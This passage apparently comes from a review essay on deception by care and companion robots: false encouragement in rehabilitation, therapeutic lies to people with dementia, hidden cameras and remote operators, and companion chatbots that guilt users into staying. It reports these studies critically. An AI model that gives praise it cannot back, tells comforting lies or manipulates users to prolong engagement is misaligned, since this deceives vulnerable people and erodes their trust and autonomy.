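| Average rating | Control | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | 3.06 | 3.72 | 3.90 |
| Likeability | 3.31 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.52 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Expertise | 3.66 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Responsibility the robot should have for monitoring the patient | 2.34 | 2.71 | 2.94 |

The lower-risk robot kept about four-fifths of the gain in goodwill and likeability without claiming any feelings. The higher-risk robot still scored significantly higher on both, but not on trustworthiness or expertise.

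Of 120 participants, 67 found the higher-risk robot the most motivating and 41 chose the lower-risk one. When asked which they would rather work with, 60 of 121 chose the higher-risk robot and the rest chose one of the others. People who preferred the higher-risk robot liked its more human and caring manner, while those who preferred the lower-risk version called it more honest. Some participants found one of the social robots most motivating but would still rather have worked with the control. Winkle and colleagues concluded that users should be able to adjust how lifelike a coach is.

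The ratings for monitoring matter most for safety. Participants thought the higher-risk robot should have more responsibility for monitoring the patient, although nothing in the videos showed that it could monitor her any better. A friendly manner may lead people to assume that a robot can do more of a therapist's job. Winkle and colleagues consider the risk of overtrust low, because people gave the therapist much more responsibility (about 3.7) than any of the robots. In the first experiment, people who had exercised with Pepper gave it similar responsibility whatever it had said to them. The link between warmth and trust in monitoring is plausible, but the evidence for it so far comes only from videos.

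Video also limits what the study can show about deception. Most viewers said that none of the robots was deceptive, so the study could not establish that the rewritten lines were less deceptive. Winkle and colleagues suspect that deception is easier to dismiss when it happens to somebody else. The viewers also didn't exercise, so it is unknown whether they would have done as many repetitions with the honest version.

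### Happy reactions to wrong answers

Pepper's encouragement was vague, but a robot can also give plainly false feedback. Shim and Arkin tested this with 34 people aged 58 to 95, who sorted pills into weekly organisers while listening to recorded lists of letters. Ten times, the recording stopped and they were asked for the third letter from the end. The robot NAO made a happy gesture after a right answer and a sad one after a wrong answer. For half the participants, NAO also reacted happily to wrong answers once the participant had made more than two mistakes, which happened about twice per person.

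The false reactions did not improve accuracy. The deceived group averaged 5.3 right answers out of ten and the other group 6.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the deceived group reported less frustration (p = 0.044), less time pressure (p = 0.009) and less effort (p = 0.006). Since Shim and Arkin compared six such ratings, chance could easily produce one p-value below 0.05. Under a strict correction for six tests (0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008), only the difference in effort remains significant.

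Shim and Arkin interpret these results as a sign of greater engagement. Another possible explanation is that people tried less hard after the robot told them they were doing well. In rehabilitation, that could slow progress, although slower progress might be acceptable for someone who would otherwise give up.

Money may also have affected the results. The researchers had told participants that they would earn less if they missed more questions, although everyone received the full 15 dollars. A happy robot therefore seemed to indicate higher pay, which could have reduced participants' frustration regardless of what they thought of the robot.

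Each participant also did the task with a screen in place of the robot. The screen turned green or red to give feedback, which was also false for the deceived group. On average, participants rated the robot's feedback as more trustworthy than the screen's (4.42 against 4.02 out of 5), although it was no more accurate. One described "a sense of wanting to please the robot". The participants were older volunteers, not patients, but the tasks resembled exercises for people with Parkinson's disease, who might feel the same wish to please.

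### Displays that make people push harder

Some rehabilitation researchers have used false feedback to get more effort out of people, with robots that do not behave socially. In their systems, a person presses or moves against a robotic device while a screen shows the force or distance. The software gradually changes the scale, so the person must push harder to get the same result on the screen. In *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation*, Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky (2007) explain that this might help because patients may fall short of what they could do due to old habits, a fear of failure or a belief that the task is too hard.

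The distortion in the feedback must be too small to notice. Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2004), in *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired*, found that the smallest difference in force people could detect was 31 per cent for older adults and 46 per cent for one person with a motor impairment. Distortion based on these limits led the older adults to produce 72.5 per cent more force, and the person with the impairment 97.7 per cent more.

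People in a robotic rehabilitation study seem to have judged their effort by looking at the screen. In *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion*, Brewer, Fagan and colleagues (2005) found that the displayed force accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in ratings of effort, even when the display was false.

There is little evidence that patients benefit. In Brewer's (2006) *Visual Feedback Manipulation for Hand Rehabilitation in a Robotic Environment*, three people with long-term effects of stroke or brain injury followed the false display to levels above what their initial assessments had predicted. All three improved in function, but with so few patients it is hard to separate the effect of the distortion from that of practice. When Matsuoka and colleagues exaggerated healthy adults' errors by 20 per cent, the adults did not learn a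 pinching movement faster overall.

These systems at least measure the true force, since the software needs it to create the distortion, and a therapist could use that measurement to set a safe limit. A coach that praises movements it has not measured offers no such protection. If a bar on a screen can change how hard a push feels, praise such as "great form" might also change how seriously a patient takes an ache, though none of these experiments tested spoken praise.

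### Coaches that use language models

Pepper's sympathetic lines came from a script, but a language model can write a sympathetic reply to almost anything. Shah and Mukhanov (2026), in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, analysed 4,352 messages between 38 university students and a wellbeing coach, and found that students asked it for guidance and expressed their emotions to it. The coach was a chatbot, but the study was meant to inform the design of robots.

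A robot coach of this kind can help people. *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025) describes a trial by Kian and colleagues in which a robot with a language model led university students at home through daily exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The students' distress and short-term anxiety fell significantly, and the robot did better than a chatbot or worksheets. The comparison suggests that having a physical robot helps, but it does not show whether expressions of sympathy were responsible.

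Studies that varied how empathetic the tone was have found that people barely notice the difference. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025), 60 people interacted with either a robot or a chatbot, with or without an empathetic tone. The robot scored 25.3 for perceived empathy with the empathetic tone and 25.7 without it, and none of the four groups differed significantly. A sample this small could miss a subtle effect.

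People may respond to empathy that they do not notice. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), 13 people used three versions of a chatbot that coached physical activity over six weeks. They often could not tell the versions apart, but empathy still influenced their behaviour. A chatbot study with 13 participants is weak evidence about robots, but the result agrees with the Pepper experiment, in which the repetitions changed and the ratings did not. Asking people may therefore be a poor way to find out whether a coach's empathy affects them.

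Language models also make it easier to give feedback that sounds well informed. Bossema, Ben Allouch and colleagues (2025) tried this in a drawing course for people aged 65 and over, described in *LLM-enhanced Interactions in Human-Robot Collaborative Drawing with Older Adults*. Participants enjoyed talking to the robot, but said that its feedback sometimes lacked an understanding of the context and what they were trying to achieve. They could look at their own drawings and disagree, whereas patients often cannot see the joint they are exercising and may not know what the movement should look like. A language model could tell a patient that his shoulder looks looser today without receiving any camera image, because it can generate that remark from the conversation alone.

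### "Great form" from a robot that only counts

Suppose a man with a painful shoulder has to raise his arm to the side ten times, and his physiotherapist lends him a robot for the days between appointments. The robot uses a camera to count a lift whenever his wrist rises above a set height, and it says "great form" after every fifth lift. By the eighth lift his shoulder hurts, so he hitches it towards his ear and leans away to get the arm up. His wrist still reaches the set height, and the robot praises his form again after the tenth lift.

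The praise contains no information about his form, since he would have heard it however he moved. But he assumes that the robot is checking. Say he starts out 60 per cent sure that he is doing the exercise correctly, and thinks that the robot would praise 90 per cent of correct sets and 20 per cent of incorrect ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives his confidence after the first "great form":

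(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87

If he treats the robot's second "great form" as an independent check, his confidence rises to about 97 per cent, when it should have stayed at 60. The numbers are invented, but they show how a careful person can become almost certain by reasoning correctly from a false belief about what the robot measures.

In Danaher's terms, "great form" is superficial state deception, because it suggests that the robot can assess movement when it can't. It is also external state deception when the man's form is poor. When his form is good, the praise is true, but he is still wrong to think that the robot has checked his shoulder. The robot could instead say "That's ten", which its measurements would support.

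If he carries on through the pain because of the praise, he is overtrusting the robot, which means relying on it more than its abilities justify. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, cites a definition by Wagner and colleagues in which a person who overtrusts a robot underestimates the chance that it will make a mistake, the loss that would result, or both. The man underestimates the chance of a mistake because he thinks the robot can see his shoulder. He may also underestimate the loss if he takes the praise to mean that the pain is harmless.

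His trust in the physiotherapist may add to the problem. *Neurorehabilitation robotics* points out that therapists constantly assess how patients speak and behave. A patient may expect the robot his therapist chose to do some of this too. The article describes trust in rehabilitation robots as a relationship between patient, robot and therapist, and says researchers know little about how it works.

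Experience corrects overtrust only if people notice the robot's mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes a study in which older adults liked a warm robot but trusted it much less after it made a mistake with medication. The man with the painful shoulder gets a correct count and some friendly words, and sees no mistake. Even a visible failure may not correct overtrust. Aroyo and colleagues cite an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which people in a staged emergency tended to follow a robot that had already malfunctioned instead of the emergency signs.

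Checking his form would take much more than counting. *Online compensation detecting for real-time reduction of compensatory motions during reaching* tested a system that detected when stroke survivors used other parts of the body to help a weak arm. Its audio and visual feedback reduced trunk leaning and twisting, but did not significantly reduce shoulder hitching. A coach could therefore detect the man's mistake and still fail to correct it.

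Existing robot coaches vary in how much they measure. The stroke-rehabilitation system in *A robot goes to rehab* has patients put objects in order, which software can check, so the Pepper robot can truthfully say "You were not right, but try again". The coach in Kaushik and Simmons's *Older Adults' Preferences for Feedback Cadence from an Exercise Coach Robot* (2026) evaluates exercises as people perform them.

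ZEST-E, a robot for people with Parkinson's disease, is closer to the counting robot. It holds out a soft target, awards a point for each touch and says things like "you're doing great". It adjusts the target's position to the person's performance, but a touch doesn't show whether the person moved well. In *Exercise Specialists' Evaluation of Robot-Led Rehabilitative Exercise for People with Parkinson's Disease* (Lamsey, Wells and colleagues, 2025), 11 specialists tried the robot. One wanted patients to have such a robot at home, partly because therapists often cannot help with form when they are not there. If a professional hopes that a robot will help with form, patients could reasonably assume that its praise refers to their form.

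Blanchard, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Feasibility of Supervision of Stretching Exercises by a Humanoid Robot Coach*, tested a robot that did check form, with patients who had chronic low back pain. The robot used a camera to compare each stretch with a model that therapists had recorded, and gave corrections such as "Your trunk was not flexed enough". Before the first session, a physiotherapist spent five minutes explaining what the robot could do. Twelve patients stretched with the robot for half an hour a day over three weeks, while 15 stretched with a physiotherapist.

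Pain and disability changed by similar amounts in both groups. The robot group completed 82 per cent of the movements in the first week but 47 per cent in the third, so accurate feedback did not keep them interested. Staff recorded six muscle or joint problems in the robot group that might have been related to the study, and three in the other group. The difference may be due to chance because there were so few patients. Both groups spent another two and a half hours a day on conventional rehabilitation, which could have caused some of the problems.

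## Lies told for the user's good

People with dementia sometimes ask for a husband or a parent who has died. If a carer answers truthfully, the person may feel they are learning of the death for the first time, and the carer may have to tell them again an hour later. Many carers say something like "they'll come tomorrow" instead. This is called therapeutic lying when it is meant to help the person receiving care and not the carer. People with dementia will ask talking robots the same question, and somebody has to decide how the robots should answer.

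### What human carers do

Carers have options besides telling the truth and lying. An inquiry panel of the Mental Health Foundation (2022), a British charity, arranged the options on a scale: telling the whole truth, looking for an alternative meaning, distracting, going along with the person's belief, and lying. For example, a woman who asks for her husband at dusk might be lonely, and a carer who looks for that meaning can respond to the loneliness. The panel thought carers should always start as close to the whole truth as possible. *A Tangled Web* (2021) similarly accepts that kind deception can be justified but argues that there are often more respectful and less risky ways to help.

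In practice, clinicians and carers are not always careful about lying. Casey, Lynch and colleagues describe in *Telling 'a good' or 'white lie'* a training programme in which clinicians realised that they lied to patients more often than they had thought. The lies do not always serve the patient. Cox, Cheong and Ooi report in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) that carers also lie to get people to take medicine and to save time on explanations. They cite a study of Norwegian nursing homes in which staff used white lies alongside threats and chairs too low for residents to get out of. Cox and colleagues attribute some of this deception to a lack of resources and consider it harder to defend.

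Casey and colleagues held focus groups in Ireland and Northern Ireland about lying to people with dementia, with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 unpaid carers. Some people with memory problems at first rejected all lies because of their personal beliefs about truth, then made an exception for lies that prevent distress. Participants also took the stage of dementia into account. One wanted to hear about a death "because I'm at that stage", meaning a stage at which they could still understand the news. Participants thought a lie was never acceptable if the person was likely to notice it, and some feared that being lied to would take away more of their control over their lives.

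Earlier interviews by Day and colleagues had similar results. People with dementia accepted lies that were in a person's best interests, but not lies that caused distress or devalued the person. They also stressed that lying could reduce their autonomy.

The carers were divided about lying too. One had "no qualms about telling a massive whopper" to keep someone in a good mood. Another was unhappy about leading a confused man "further into the fog". *Should I Lie*, from the Institute of Public Health in Ireland, reports that carers also told the truth, moved the conversation on, reframed the situation or used distraction.

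Both groups said that a carer must know the person before lying to them. One carer knew that the woman in their care would accept a brother's absence only if she was told he was at work, because "he is not allowed to be enjoying himself". An equally well-meaning stranger could easily have said that he was on holiday and upset her.

### What changes when a robot answers

A robot could store the fact about the brother. But the focus groups also wanted the person telling the lie to mean well and feel for the listener, and a robot cannot be assumed to do either. The good intentions have to come from whoever wrote its rules or prompt, who may never have met the user.

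Judging when a lie is appropriate is also hard for a robot. Cox and colleagues explain that carers often remind people in early dementia of the date, the weather and who their relatives are, but these reminders can distress people in the later stages. A robot would need to recognise which approach suits each person at the time. A setting such as "late stage: do not mention the death" would not be enough, because a person's understanding can change between morning and evening.

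Mistakes would also spread further than those of a nurse with poor judgement, who affects only one ward. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots in dementia care and each hears such a question three times a day. If they all follow one rule, it produces over a million lies a year. If the robots misjudge one user in twenty, 50 people regularly hear either a lie they can see through or a truth they cannot bear. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), which compares white lies by AI with those of doctors, mentions the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea of "cumulative harm". The idea applies here because each lie may look harmless while the practice as a whole gives people less reason to believe what robots tell them.

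A robot could have the advantage of keeping to one story, whereas on a ward one nurse may say that a patient's husband is at work and the next that he is dead. But Cox and colleagues note that a therapeutic lie may work less well the more often a carer uses it, so carers have to find new ones. A robot would also need the freedom to find new lies, and it is unclear whether people would accept that.

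A language model can easily invent new lies, but its reasons for lying may be poor. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reproduces a text model's answer, not a robot's, on lying to a mother with late-stage dementia about her husband's death. The answer largely defends the lie as compassionate, but it includes a warning that her cognitive decline might "eventually allow her to notice the contradiction", when decline would make her less likely to notice it.

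Deciding in advance how a robot should answer gives a family time to discuss the question, whereas a nurse who is asked in a corridor about a patient's dead husband has only seconds to reply. If the family discusses it early enough, the person with dementia can say what she would want.

### Matthias's conditions and a widow's question

Andreas Matthias's *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015) is the best-known attempt to define when a robot may deceive a patient. It is mainly about robots that mislead users about what the robots can do, and it sets four conditions for acceptable deception, based on trust and autonomy. As Cox and colleagues summarise them, the deception must be in the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, not lead to harm, and be transparent. Matthias holds that deception that meets these conditions is permissible and sometimes the right thing to do.

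Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, describe a good test case. Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and lives with a robot that does household chores and monitors her mood and vital signs. She asks it when her husband, Steven, will be home. Steven died about three years ago, but she cannot remember his death, and mentioning it may bring back painful memories. If the robot ignores her, she will probably ask again. The robot tells her he will be home soon.

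The lie is probably in Maria's best interests for the next few minutes, but after that it depends on what she does. The promise that Steven will arrive "soon" cannot come true, and she might wait by the door or refuse to go to bed until he does. A human carer would notice this and change the story. If the robot cannot, the lie may also fail the condition about harm.

Autonomy is a harder condition to meet, because Matthias requires the lie to increase Maria's autonomy, and it may only preserve it. A defender could reasonably argue that Maria can still choose her dinner or her clothes when she is calm, but not when she is grieving, so the lie protects the choices she has left. But the lie also stops her from finding out where her husband is, which she was trying to do.

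Transparency seems impossible, because a lie will not comfort Maria if the robot tells her it is lying. The condition makes more sense for the cases Matthias had in mind, since a user can enjoy a robot's friendliness while knowing it is artificial. For Maria, transparency would have to mean that her family and carers know what the robot says and can check it, or that she agreed to such lies while she could still understand them. Her earlier consent would also strengthen the argument that the lie respects her autonomy. Without that consent, the lie fails at least one of the four conditions and probably two.

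A better reply would be, "You're thinking about Steven. What was he like?" This gives Maria a chance to talk about him without telling her that he is alive. It isn't completely honest, because the robot withholds the fact that he died and she may infer that he is coming home. But it makes no false promise, and a robot with a language model could carry on the conversation. If she insists on an answer, the robot still has to choose between telling the truth and lying, though this may happen less often.

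### Which lies onlookers accept

Rosero and colleagues recruited 498 people online and gave each of them one of three stories. Some read about Maria (external state deception). Others read about a housekeeping robot that secretly filmed a guest in a holiday rental (hidden state deception). The rest read about a shop robot that complained while helping to carry a couch that it would be "really sore tomorrow", so a worker called Anita told it to stop and asked a colleague to help instead (superficial state deception). Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the deceptiveness of the behaviour from 0 to 100.

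| Story | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about Maria's husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 |
| Secret recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 |
| Pretended soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the pretended soreness but approved of it far more. When Rosero and colleagues asked how they would justify it, 64 mentioned preventing harm, 34 mentioned sparing her feelings, and only 10 said nothing could justify it. But the approval ratings had a standard deviation of 59.4, so many people must have disapproved.

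Of 161 participants, 58 said that the secret recording was unjustifiable and 38 offered one of the common justifications, such as security after local robberies. Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, writes that most participants thought the recording could not be justified, but 58 is only about a third of them. The recording was also the only story in which most people thought that someone besides the robot had been deceptive, usually the owner or manager of the house. In Maria's story, 132 people blamed nobody else, although somebody must have designed the robot to answer as it did.

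These results do not show that people prefer external state deception in general. Each type of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differed in who benefited. The lie to Maria was for her own sake, the recording seemed to serve the owner, and the pretended soreness left another worker to carry the couch. A robot that lied to Maria about her bank balance would also commit external state deception, and few people would approve. Maria's story also presented the alternatives as unworkable and didn't mention distraction. When asked what behaviour they had been rating, only 110 of the 169 people clearly named the lie.

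*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Pennsylvania State University, looked at lies told to someone who is learning a task. The researchers sent three online surveys to 100 Americans each and analysed 86, 82 and 78 responses. In one scenario, a 70-year-old learning to sort pills hears false encouragement. In another, a swimming teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, but does not intend to. In the other two, an opponent in the board game Connect 4 plays badly on purpose or lets the learner cheat. Each person answered several questions about each scenario, and the table shows the percentage of answers that accepted the deception.

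| Scenario | Human deceiver | Robot, text only | Robot, with videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24 | 14 | 23 |
| Swimming, child | 29 | 18 | 33 (no video for this scenario) |
| Board game, older adult | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| Board game, child | 71 | 51 | 51 |

Risk made the clearest difference to whether people accepted deception. Most rejected it in the pill and swimming scenarios, and the most common reason in the pill scenario was that a mistake could seriously harm or kill someone. People who accepted letting a player win often said that it was only a game or that it kept the player happy. Some who objected found it patronising to the older player. Melo Cruz and colleagues concluded from the text surveys that people judge robots and humans similarly, but acceptance was lower for the robot in all four scenarios, and was 20 percentage points lower in the game with a child.

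The effect of age is less certain. When the learner was calm and doing well, 24 people in the text survey about robots accepted lying to the child but not to the older adult, and only 5 accepted the reverse. But the child was learning to swim and the adult was sorting pills, so the task may explain the difference. In the board game, where the task was the same for both ages, age made no significant difference in seven of nine comparisons.

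Onlookers approved of a kind lie to Maria but rejected kind lies to the person learning to sort pills. One explanation is that the learner needs the truth to act safely, while Maria can do very little with the truth about Steven. If so, people care less about a robot's good intentions than about whether its lie hides something the user could act on. The same reasoning would count against the robot NAO's happy gestures after wrong answers if a patient relied on those gestures to learn a risky task.

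All these judgements come from people who read or watched a story about somebody else. The participants' average age was 37 in Rosero's study and about 40 in Melo Cruz and colleagues' study. The people with memory problems in Ireland considered lies that others might tell them, and they raised worries about dignity and control that hardly appear in the common justifications for lying to Maria.

### Trust after a lie

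Esposito and colleagues reviewed experiments on how robot deception affects people. They found 16 studies with 2,663 participants, but 1,565 of these came from a single study on how a robot's explanations of its deception affect trust and blame. The experiments were too different to combine statistically, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. Most of the deceptions, such as cheating in games, misleading arm movements and false smiles, had little to do with care.

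Trust usually fell when people noticed the deception. In an experiment by Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb, a robot denied its mistake and blamed the participant. The 14 participants then entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game and rated it as less kind and less trustworthy, though no less intelligent. Rogers, Webber and Howard had a robot lie about whether police were present during a simulated drive. Trust fell once people learned of the lie, whichever apology the robot gave.

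In a study by Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi, who also co-wrote the review, a robot gave wrong suggestions to people playing a memory card game. The 37 participants had less faith in the robot's abilities when it misled them, and those who received more wrong suggestions were less willing to accept later suggestions. These effects may have little to do with lying, because players can't easily tell a dishonest robot from a faulty one. In an experiment by Short and colleagues, a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors. People tended to think it had malfunctioned when it announced the wrong result, but they thought it was cheating when it changed its hand after seeing theirs.

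The same cheating robot was more engaging than an honest one, although people judged its character more harshly. Robots that disguised where they were heading also seemed more entertaining but less trustworthy. People could notice these deceptions and enjoy them as part of a game, so the results provide little evidence about whether a comforting lie would make a care robot better company.

The closest example to a white lie is a robot referee that Vázquez and colleagues tested with 24 students. The only thing at stake was a game of whack-a-mole, in which the robot secretly awarded close rounds to whoever had been losing. Players struggled to tell when it was doing this, and learning the truth afterwards did not make them less willing to play again. However, trust fell when the referee went from honest to deceptive and rose when it went from deceptive to honest.

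None of the 16 experiments tested a lie like the one told to Maria. Maria might keep trusting the robot, because she may never discover the lie or may forget that she did. But her daughter might stop trusting it if she overhears it promise Maria that Maria's father is on his way, and then wonders whether it tells her the truth about Maria's medicine.

Warning people that a robot may lie can also make them trust it less. Melo Cruz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rogers and Howard in which trust fell after a robot said that it could lie, although participants never saw it do so. This is a problem for Matthias's transparency condition, because the openness that makes a lie more acceptable may also make the robot less believable when it tells the truth. Arkin, in *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, warns that people may one day be unable to trust their own intelligent devices. A woman in early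 dementia who agrees that her robot may one day lie to her about her husband has a reason to doubt it now, when it tells her that she has already taken her pills.

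## Sensors, remote operators and commercial aims that users do not see

A robot can mislead people without telling them anything false. Someone who chats with a companion robot sees its face and hears its voice, but may not know where its camera is, whether a person elsewhere is listening, or how its maker earns money. A friendly appearance gives users little reason to ask.

### Eyes that are not cameras

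When a person looks away, others can usually assume that he has stopped watching them. But a robot's eyes can be drawings on a screen, while a camera in its forehead or chest records regardless of where the eyes point. *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), a law review article on home robots, gives the example of a robot that averts its eyes while a concealed camera films.

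The article predicts three kinds of privacy problem, and one camera in a bedroom could cause all three. Data privacy problems concern what information a robot collects and where that information goes. Boundary management problems arise when people lose control over what others learn about them, control they normally keep by shutting a door or lowering their voice. Social or relational problems arise when, for example, someone confides in a robot because it seems like a friend.

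Kaminski and colleagues propose five principles in response. Three are familiar from data protection: collecting as little data as possible, specifying its purpose, and limiting its use. The fourth, dynamic feedback and participation, means keeping people informed and involved as the robot operates. The fifth, honest anthropomorphism, means that humanlike features should not mislead people about what a robot can do. A faceless robot vacuum cleaner could violate the first four, but the fifth applies only to machines with lifelike cues.

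Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, classify the ways designers can violate that last principle and call such violations dishonest anthropomorphism. As Danaher summarises their argument, humanlike features make people automatically expect a robot to behave like a human. But the robot may have abilities that no human has, such as seeing in infrared. Such a robot could still see someone who turned off the lamp for privacy before undressing. Leong and Selinger worry that malicious people could exploit such mistakes to watch and manipulate users, so they want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from humans.

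Damiano and Dumouchel, who defend emotional robots, hold that people can respond to a robot's emotional cues without believing anything false. Danaher reads their view as still allowing that it is deceptive to use such cues to hide an ulterior motive.

It is less clear whether a face makes people more or less careful. *People Can Be So Fake* (Calo, 2010) describes experiments in which people revealed less about themselves, and even skipped sensitive questions, when a virtual person appeared on the screen. The effects did not depend on how familiar people were with technology, and persisted when experimenters explained that nobody would see the results. Brookings, however, argues that a robot's resemblance to a human or an animal lulls people into being less guarded than they are with other digital products.

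Both could be right if whether people feel watched depends on the robot's eyes and not its camera. A user might then be careful while the robot faces her and relax when it turns away or seems to sleep, even though it records just as much. Researchers could test this by having a robot close its eyes in half of its conversations and comparing what people disclose.

The person watching may also be a relative. Kubota and colleagues note that carers may use cameras to check whether someone with dementia has fallen or wandered off, which reduces that person's privacy. If the camera is inside a companion robot, a mother may think she is alone with a pet while the daughter who installed it can watch her.

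### A robot toy that shared children's locations

A concealed function can also be in the app that controls the robot. In 2025 the FTC, an American consumer protection agency, took action against Apitor, a Chinese company that sells robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. Children program and control the toys through a free app. According to the government's complaint, Android users had to turn on location sharing to use the app, which contained JPush, a software kit from another Chinese company. The complaint alleged that the app sent users' precise locations to JPush's servers, and that the kit's developer could use them for any purpose, including advertising.

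Apitor claimed in its privacy policies that it followed the American rule on children's online privacy. The complaint alleges that the company neither told parents about the collection nor obtained their consent. The Justice Department announced a court order resolving the case. The settlement requires Apitor to make sure that other companies' software in its products follows the rule, and to delete the data unless it notifies parents and gets their consent. It also includes a $500,000 penalty, suspended because Apitor could not pay.

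The privacy policy misled parents, and the toys' looks had little to do with it. The location came from the phone or tablet, so a parent who took the robot apart would have found nothing suspicious. Talking companions carry a similar risk because their makers often buy speech recognition or a language model from other companies. A robot's maker may not know everything this software collects, so it could give families false assurances that it sincerely believes.

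### People who speak and act through robots

In remote operation, a hidden or distant person controls the robot. Researchers call its use in experiments the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain in the story. It lets them study how people respond to a robot before anyone has built the software to run it.

A researcher at the MIT Media Lab has described speaking through a small fluffy robot called Mox at a Boston preschool in 2013. The researcher hid in a kitchenette with a laptop, headphones and a microphone while 17 children in the classroom took turns telling Mox about their favourite animals. Through the robot, the researcher replied to each child with an interesting fact, in a voice shifted to a higher pitch.

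A child in this position can be wrong about the robot's ability, since Mox seems to understand whatever a preschooler says. She can also be wrong about who is listening, because when she tells Mox a secret, she is telling an adult she cannot see. Many of the children who met Robovie would have trusted it with a secret, and most did not believe that a person was controlling it. Parents can consent to such a study, but their consent does not change what the child believes. In *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots* (2015), Westlund and Breazeal, who worked with robots like Mox, asked which deceptions are acceptable.

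Researchers can also tell users about the operator. In a trial of the robot Telenoid, they told people with dementia that someone was speaking through it, which made it rather like a telephone with a body. Some people may forget the explanation, just as some forgot that a robot cat was a machine, but the mistake is smaller. Someone who thinks Telenoid understands her is wrong about where the understanding comes from, but a person is listening to her.

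Some robots sold for the home now include remote operation. NEO, a humanoid from the Californian company 1X, is mainly a housekeeper and not a socially assistive robot, but it also talks and wears a soft knitted suit. 1X offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned the first American deliveries for 2026.

Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the owner schedules a session and lists chores that are difficult for NEO. An operator in a virtual-reality headset then controls the robot, and its software learns from the work. NEO did nothing autonomously in a trial with a Wall Street Journal reporter, according to Fortune (2025). Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, which makes NEO, said that the robot would do most household tasks by itself when it shipped, but OODA Loop later reported that the company had not specified which ones.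 BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree has told customers that most tasks will need remote operation while its robots learn.

1X is open with buyers about the operators. Børnich told the reporter that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 does so "because you're okay with that social contract", and that the company cannot improve the robot without customers' data. The Robot Report lists two protections: NEO will not enter certain zones of the home, and people's faces can be blurred. Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* reports 1X's claim that rings on NEO's ears light up when an operator is in control. But other people in the home, such as a visiting grandchild or a parent with dementia, have not accepted that contract and may not know what a lit ring means.

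Remote operation can also mislead buyers, even those who know about it. Suppose an operator uses a robot to bring an elderly man a glass of water on Monday, and he does not notice the lights that show an operator is in control. He now seems to have good evidence that the robot can carry a glass safely. On Tuesday the robot tries alone and spills water where he walks. People normally learn from experience how far to trust a machine, but he judged this one partly by the operator's skill.

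### Income from longer conversations

A companion's maker also has commercial aims, which are harder to notice than a camera. A company that charges only once, for the robot, earns no more if the owner talks to it for longer, but one that charges a monthly subscription earns more the longer customers stay. If a fraction *c* of customers cancels each month, the average subscription lasts about 1/*c* months, so reducing monthly cancellations from 5 per cent to 4 per cent lengthens the average from 20 months to 25 and brings in a quarter more from each customer.

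This incentive can shape what a companion says even if nobody at the company writes a manipulative line. Developers can try two versions of a prompt, keep the one whose users talk longer or cancel less often, and repeat this every few weeks. If "Don't go yet, I get lonely" keeps more people than "Goodbye, see you tomorrow", developers using this method will keep the pleading version, even if nobody has thought about why it works. Users hear affection and can't see the figures that led developers to choose it.

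A companion could also ask for money directly. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) imagines a robot that claims to love its owner and asks the owner to buy it brothers and sisters. People with dementia would be especially vulnerable to such requests. Kubota and colleagues list dark patterns among the risks of personalised robots for this group, and point out that their declining memory and reasoning already expose them to financial exploitation.

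The best evidence of emotional pressure comes from chatbots rather than robots. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In roughly two out of five, the chatbot replied with a tactic that could delay the user's departure. Some chatbots made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and others wrote as if they were physically holding the user back. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased people's activity in the chat after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

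People who recognised the tactics as manipulative were more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that looked only at the length of conversations could lose customers. De Freitas and colleagues did not test robots, and a robot's body could make the tactics more or less effective. A robot can follow someone to the door or hang its head, which may be harder to ignore than text, but the person can end the conversation by leaving the room.

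ElliQ is designed to start conversations often. This may be what an isolated person needs, but it could also produce usage figures that help to sell the robot, so it does not by itself show that the robot serves its maker at the user's expense. How a companion behaves when its user wants to stop is better evidence, because the interests of user and maker are more likely to conflict then.

### The closure of Moxie

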